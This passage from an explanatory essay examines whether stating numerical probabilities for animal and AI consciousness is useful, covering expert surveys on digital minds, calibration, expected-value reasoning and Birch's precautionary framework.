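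The surveys' different questions weaken that argument. Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system with subjective experience, however slight, while Caviola and Saad asked about systems with a roughly human capacity for welfare. People who give the same probability to a more demanding claim are more confident about digital minds, so similar medians would be expected if Caviola and Saad's smaller sample did lean towards believers. Their survey also counted brain simulations, which makes its claim easier to satisfy, but probably not by much, because the median respondent gave only a 15% chance that the first digital minds would be brain simulations.

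The AI researchers disagreed widely about 2034: their median answer was 25%, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 60%. The other half of each group named the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and they too favoured round dates. The median was 2050 in both groups, and a quarter of the answers in each were 2034 or earlier. That year was exactly ten years away and had been an answer option in an earlier question. Nobody could answer "never" in this version, which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made the dates too early.

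The public's answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), the US public's median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, about two decades before 2050. Caviola and Saad cite another survey in which only 25% of the public thought AI could ever have "real feelings" and 44% thought it impossible. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a median of 60% for 2100, unless many people have no settled opinion and form one when a researcher asks. Dreksler and colleagues consider their own forecasts more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology.

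### The forecast for 2025

The first date Caviola and Saad asked about has now passed. If the median respondent had given a 4.5% chance that a certain company would go bankrupt by the end of 2025, anyone could now check whether it did and score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 4.5% scores 0.002 if the event did not happen and 0.91 if it did.

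Nobody can say which score applies to a forecast about digital minds, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience in a computer, let alone for a human level of welfare. People with different theories of consciousness can still disagree about whether a digital mind existed in 2025. The questionnaire warned respondents that most of its questions were very speculative and had "less precise resolution criteria" than those in other forecasting surveys. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could compare forecasts of AI progress over the same year with what happened.

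One way around the problem is to ask people to predict opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. A similar question about digital minds could be scored, but the score would measure how well people predict what experts will say.

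Caviola and Saad scored two of the respondents' predictions about their colleagues' answers, including the one about 2040, and based part of the respondents' pay on the results. Those who predicted well gave about the same probabilities for digital minds as everyone else, so the scores are no reason to trust one set of forecasts over another.

Caviola and Saad give reasons for collecting the forecasts that hold even if the numbers are inaccurate. Governments and companies have to decide how much attention to give digital minds, and they argue that even uncertain estimates show where informed people agree and disagree. Several respondents also found that choosing a number helped them think of reasons, and Caviola and Saad expected the written comments to be the most valuable part of the survey. These are fair reasons to run the survey, but they support using the comments and the spread of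 answers more than quoting "50% by 2050" alone.

Caviola and Saad planned to repeat the survey every year, although no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. A repeat would show whether opinions are changing, but not whether they are becoming more accurate. Caviola and Saad therefore want future surveys to include short-term questions with checkable answers, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become a political issue within two years.

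## Why is stating a number treated as good practice, and do the reasons hold?

Some of the experts surveyed in 2025 were reluctant to give numbers, and Muehlhauser had felt similar unease eight years earlier. He called his own reasoning ad hoc and admitted that it might seem "downright silly" to state a percentage chance that chickens are conscious. He gave one anyway, because he thought his choices already implied probabilities and because a number is easier to argue with than a vague opinion. Open Philanthropy also used numbers to improve its forecasts, and calculating an expected value requires them.

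### Choices already imply probabilities

Subjective Bayesians hold that people reveal their credences by how they act. Muehlhauser treats fish differently from both rocks and humans, so on this view he had been assigning fish something like a probability of consciousness long before he wrote one down.

But people's actions reflect their values as well as their beliefs. Someone who spends more on protecting a person than a trout may doubt that the trout feels anything, or may be sure that it does but think its pain matters less. A bet for money separates beliefs from values, and Muehlhauser described one he would accept. Someone offers him 100-to-1 odds that no fish are conscious, to be settled by a poll of leading scientists in 40 years. He would take the bet because he thinks there is a better than 1-in-100 chance that the scientists will consider at least one species of fish conscious.

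The bet is settled by scientific opinion, which could be wrong, and it shows only that his probability is above about 1%. His figure for trout was 60%. To find that figure through betting, someone would have to offer him worse and worse odds until he would risk no more than $3 to win $2. Many people have no such exact limit. They might bet on the fish only at odds that imply a probability below 30%, bet against it only at odds that imply one above 80%, and refuse every bet in between, so their choices would imply a wide range of probabilities. Coverage Critic's blog post *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) similarly argues that it is a mistake to treat all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

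A Bayesian can answer that a donor still has to fund the fish campaign or turn it down, and that each choice makes sense only if the probability that fish are conscious lies in a certain range. That is a good reason to think about roughly how likely this is, but it doesn't show that anyone has a credence of 60% rather than 50%. Muehlhauser claimed only "something like" probabilities.

### A number is easier to dispute

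In December 2017 Muehlhauser turned his other reason into general advice, arguing that readers of an analysis want to know how far to change their minds. Its author should therefore show "reasoning transparency" by saying how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. Words are often too vague for this, because readers interpret terms like "plausible" differently. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reproduces an internal Open Philanthropy list of reasons for numerical forecasts, which makes the same point. If a grant investigator writes that success "seems likely", a colleague can't tell whether that means 55% or 90%.

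The advice became well known in the movement. The Effective Altruism Forum republished it and keeps a topic page on reasoning transparency. Writers can follow the advice without giving a percentage for every claim. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote only that good sleep "seems likely" to matter for health and safety, because he had not investigated the question. He gave percentages for consciousness because producing them was a major goal of that investigation.

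Giving percentages did reveal a disagreement. Muehlhauser thought most experts would probably find his figures for mammals too low. He suggested that this was because he was more uncertain than they were, and because people who doubt that many animals are conscious rarely spend a career studying the subject. If he had written only that cows are "probably" conscious, he and the experts would have seemed to agree.

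But a percentage doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, or whether two people mean the same thing by "conscious". Muehlhauser's guide has a partial remedy for the first problem. One of its examples is an Open Philanthropy forecast about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast gave a chance of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" within 20 years. The two figures show readers how far the estimate might fall under criticism. Muehlhauser's consciousness table has no column for robustness. He warned in the nearby text that the figures were hard to justify, but people can easily quote the table without the warning.

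### Calibration needs answers

Forecasters clearly benefit from stating probabilities when they can check the results. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, noted that untrained people tend to be overconfident, and might be right only 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. In training, they assign probabilities to factual statements and look up the answers. Those who find that they are right 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure learn to say 65%. Hubbard Decision Research, a training company, reported that 80% of its trainees became perfectly calibrated on trivia questions within a few hours. Companies outside effective altruism use the practice too. Royal Dutch Shell began training its geologists this way decades ago, and they reportedly became well calibrated about which sites would produce oil.

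Open Philanthropy applied the same method to its grants. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 predictions, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have employees in two more European countries by a certain date. They had scored 743 of these as true or false. Prieto found the staff reasonably well calibrated except when they were more than 90% sure. There were only eight predictions in that range, and slightly more than half came true. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The staff usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better than they were.

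Researchers can't do any of this for consciousness, because nobody can look up the answer. Muehlhauser was well calibrated on trivia after a lot of training, but had no systematic evidence that he was well calibrated on anything else. As far as he knew, nobody could show good calibration on consciousness. Even in grantmaking, the staff left 115 predictions unassessed, some because the criteria were too vague or subjective.

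Defenders can reply that calibration is partly a general skill. Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, just by being aware of the limits of their knowledge, but that they need detailed research to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If so, training should at least discourage people from claiming to be 99% sure whether crabs are conscious.

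But this kind of caution tends to push estimates towards 50%, which is well calibrated only when about half the claims are true. That was the case for Open Philanthropy's predictions, of which 382 came true and 361 did not. Nobody knows what share of animal species or AI systems is conscious. If only a few are, someone who gives each one a 50% chance of being conscious is badly calibrated.

### Acting on made-up numbers

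Sebo and Long's argument requires very little precision. They hold that people have a duty to consider the interests of any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, just as drivers have a duty to consider a small risk of killing someone. For the sake of argument, they count a chance of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, as non-negligible, and they argue that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030. People who put the probability at 2% or at 40% can all accept the conclusion. To reject it on the facts, a person has to be more than 99.9% confident that no such system will be conscious, which is hard to justify while theories of consciousness disagree so much.

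The conclusion is also modest, because a duty to consider a being's interests leaves open how much weight they deserve. The size of the probability starts to matter if we multiply the weight by it, so that a being with a 10% chance of mattering morally gets 10% of the weight it would otherwise have.

How precise a probability needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution would prevent $1 million of harm if a system is conscious and achieve nothing if it isn't. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of consciousness is greater than its cost divided by $1 million. If it costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so people with credences of 1% and 80% should both pay for it. If it costs $100,000, the threshold is 10%, and only the second person should pay. A rough number is therefore enough to decide on the $1,000 precaution, but the decision on the $100,000 one depends on which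 person's credence is right, and nobody can check that.

Muehlhauser referred readers to an older warning about acting on such numbers, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell objected to ranking charities by a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses, because the formula treats a wild guess and a careful measurement alike. As an alternative, GiveWell pointed to the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, which in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one five-star review therefore scored about 3.8, while a beer with a hundred scored about 4.9. GiveWell wanted donors to adjust weakly supported estimates towards an ordinary value in the same way.

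GiveWell also found that, under certain assumptions, the bigger an unsupported claim is, the less it should count. Suppose experience suggests that actions have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone roughly estimates that a certain action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Averaging the two, with more weight on the less variable one, gives X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001.

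*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) starts from the view that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong then suppose that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity, which they consider a reasonable scientific view. There are about 10 billion billion insects, so together they would count for as much as 10 trillion people, more than 1,000 times the human population. Even if the supposition has only a 1% chance of being true, the expected weight of insects is over ten times humanity's. One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather change the ethical principles that lead to that conclusion.

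GiveWell's adjustment would shrink the insect total drastically, but applying it to the whole calculation is not obviously right. Much of the total comes from the number of insects, which is far better known than what an insect feels. Adjusting only the guess about each insect's capacity would be more reasonable, but that requires a prior. GiveWell had trouble choosing a prior for charities because it could not say whether to compare a deworming programme with other deworming programmes, with health charities or with charities in general. It concluded that donors can rarely make the adjustment by formula and need to rely partly on intuition. The adjusted estimate would therefore still depend on the made-up number, as well as on a second judgement about how far to adjust it.

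A funder that compares many species faces a further problem. Even if its estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low, it has probably overestimated the option that looks best. This is the "optimizer's curse" in the title of the Coverage Critic post. A funder that assigns rough probabilities to 50 kinds of animal and backs the most promising one should therefore expect that option to be worse than estimated.

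Spreading the money widely doesn't remove the risk either. To explain its use of expected value, GiveWell describes a raffle ticket worth $20 in expectation, whose holder wins either a $10,000 car or nothing. Someone who buys tickets in enough separate raffles can expect to average about $20 per ticket. Hen campaigns don't average out like this, because if hens feel nothing, every campaign fails to help them. A funder can still maximise expected value, but it can't count on getting the average result.

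In practice, funders seldom choose grants by expected-value calculations alone. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the pseudonymous blogger theviolethour notes that the Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term future, used rough expected-value calculations for only a minority of its grants. Open Philanthropy divides its money among several worldviews instead of putting it all where the estimated value is highest.

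### Deciding without a percentage

The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers the main alternative. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he asks whether a being is a "sentience candidate". A being qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about its welfare to design precautions. A being that falls short, but might qualify after more research, is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it in ways that could call for precautions. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch presents this as a practical replacement for the question "Is it sentient?", which people can't agree on how to answer.

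Birch's definition gives no percentage. He counts all adult vertebrates, adult insects, crabs and octopuses as candidates, so every animal in Muehlhauser's table is in the same category, from the chimpanzee at 85% to the crab at 7%. Nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, are investigation priorities. Birch wants citizens' panels to judge whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. His own suggestions include bans on octopus farming and on boiling animals alive without stunning them first.

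Kate Bainbridge's case shows why he favours caution. At 26 she had a brain inflammation that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. She later said she had been frightened and in pain, and had tried to hold her breath to escape it. A doctor who thought she was probably unconscious should still have treated her pain.

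Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that ordinary expected value reasoning leads to the same decision, since a small chance of terrible suffering outweighs the downsides of sedation. Rough ranges are enough to see this. They think a precautionary principle differs from expected value reasoning only if following it sometimes means giving up more than the expected harm. For example, it might mean giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of only 5. They are not sure whether Birch intends anything that strict.

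The reviewers also point out that "err on the side of caution" is unclear about which error to avoid. If fish may feel pain, caution could mean restricting fishing, but someone more worried about the livelihoods and freedom of people who fish would call it cautious to wait for stronger evidence. Birch leaves such conflicts to the panels, and the reviewers doubt that a panel would act boldly against established human interests.

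It also seems hard for the panels to avoid judging likelihood. If they impose the same burden to protect crabs as to protect trout, they ignore any difference in how likely the two are to suffer, and if they impose a lighter one for crabs because the evidence is weaker, they are using probabilities without stating them. Birch's proposals also refer to degrees of risk, since he would require a licence for companies whose work creates "even a small risk" of producing an artificial sentience candidate. His chapter on proportionality reproduces a scale from British intelligence analysis that ties words like "unlikely" to ranges of probability. Such ranges may suit the evidence better than single figures, because they make the wording clear without suggesting that anyone can tell 60% from 65%.

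Regulators can also use numbers earlier, when deciding how much evidence to demand. *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience* (Seth and Dienes 2017), a response to Birch's earlier work, recommends Bayes factors for this. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A regulator could, for example, require a factor of 3 before imposing a cheap precaution and 10 before imposing an expensive one. This wouldn't require agreement on the probability that crabs are sentient, but the regulator would still have to decide how a sentient crab is likely to behave. Researchers can favour Bayesian methods without expecting digital minds. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness*, for example, lists Seth, a neuroscientist, among the prominent sceptics about conscious AI.

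Better methods may not bring people to agree. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) expect that disputes about AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve, with some people growing attached to AI systems and others finding the idea that they are conscious absurd. They argue for ongoing public deliberation, which may reveal policies that people can support for different reasons. For example, people at 1% and 80% can both support the $1,000 precaution without settling their disagreement, but for the $100,000 one they would need a compromise that gives each side something. Bales and Gabriel acknowledge that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and there may be little time for it. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that companies will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.
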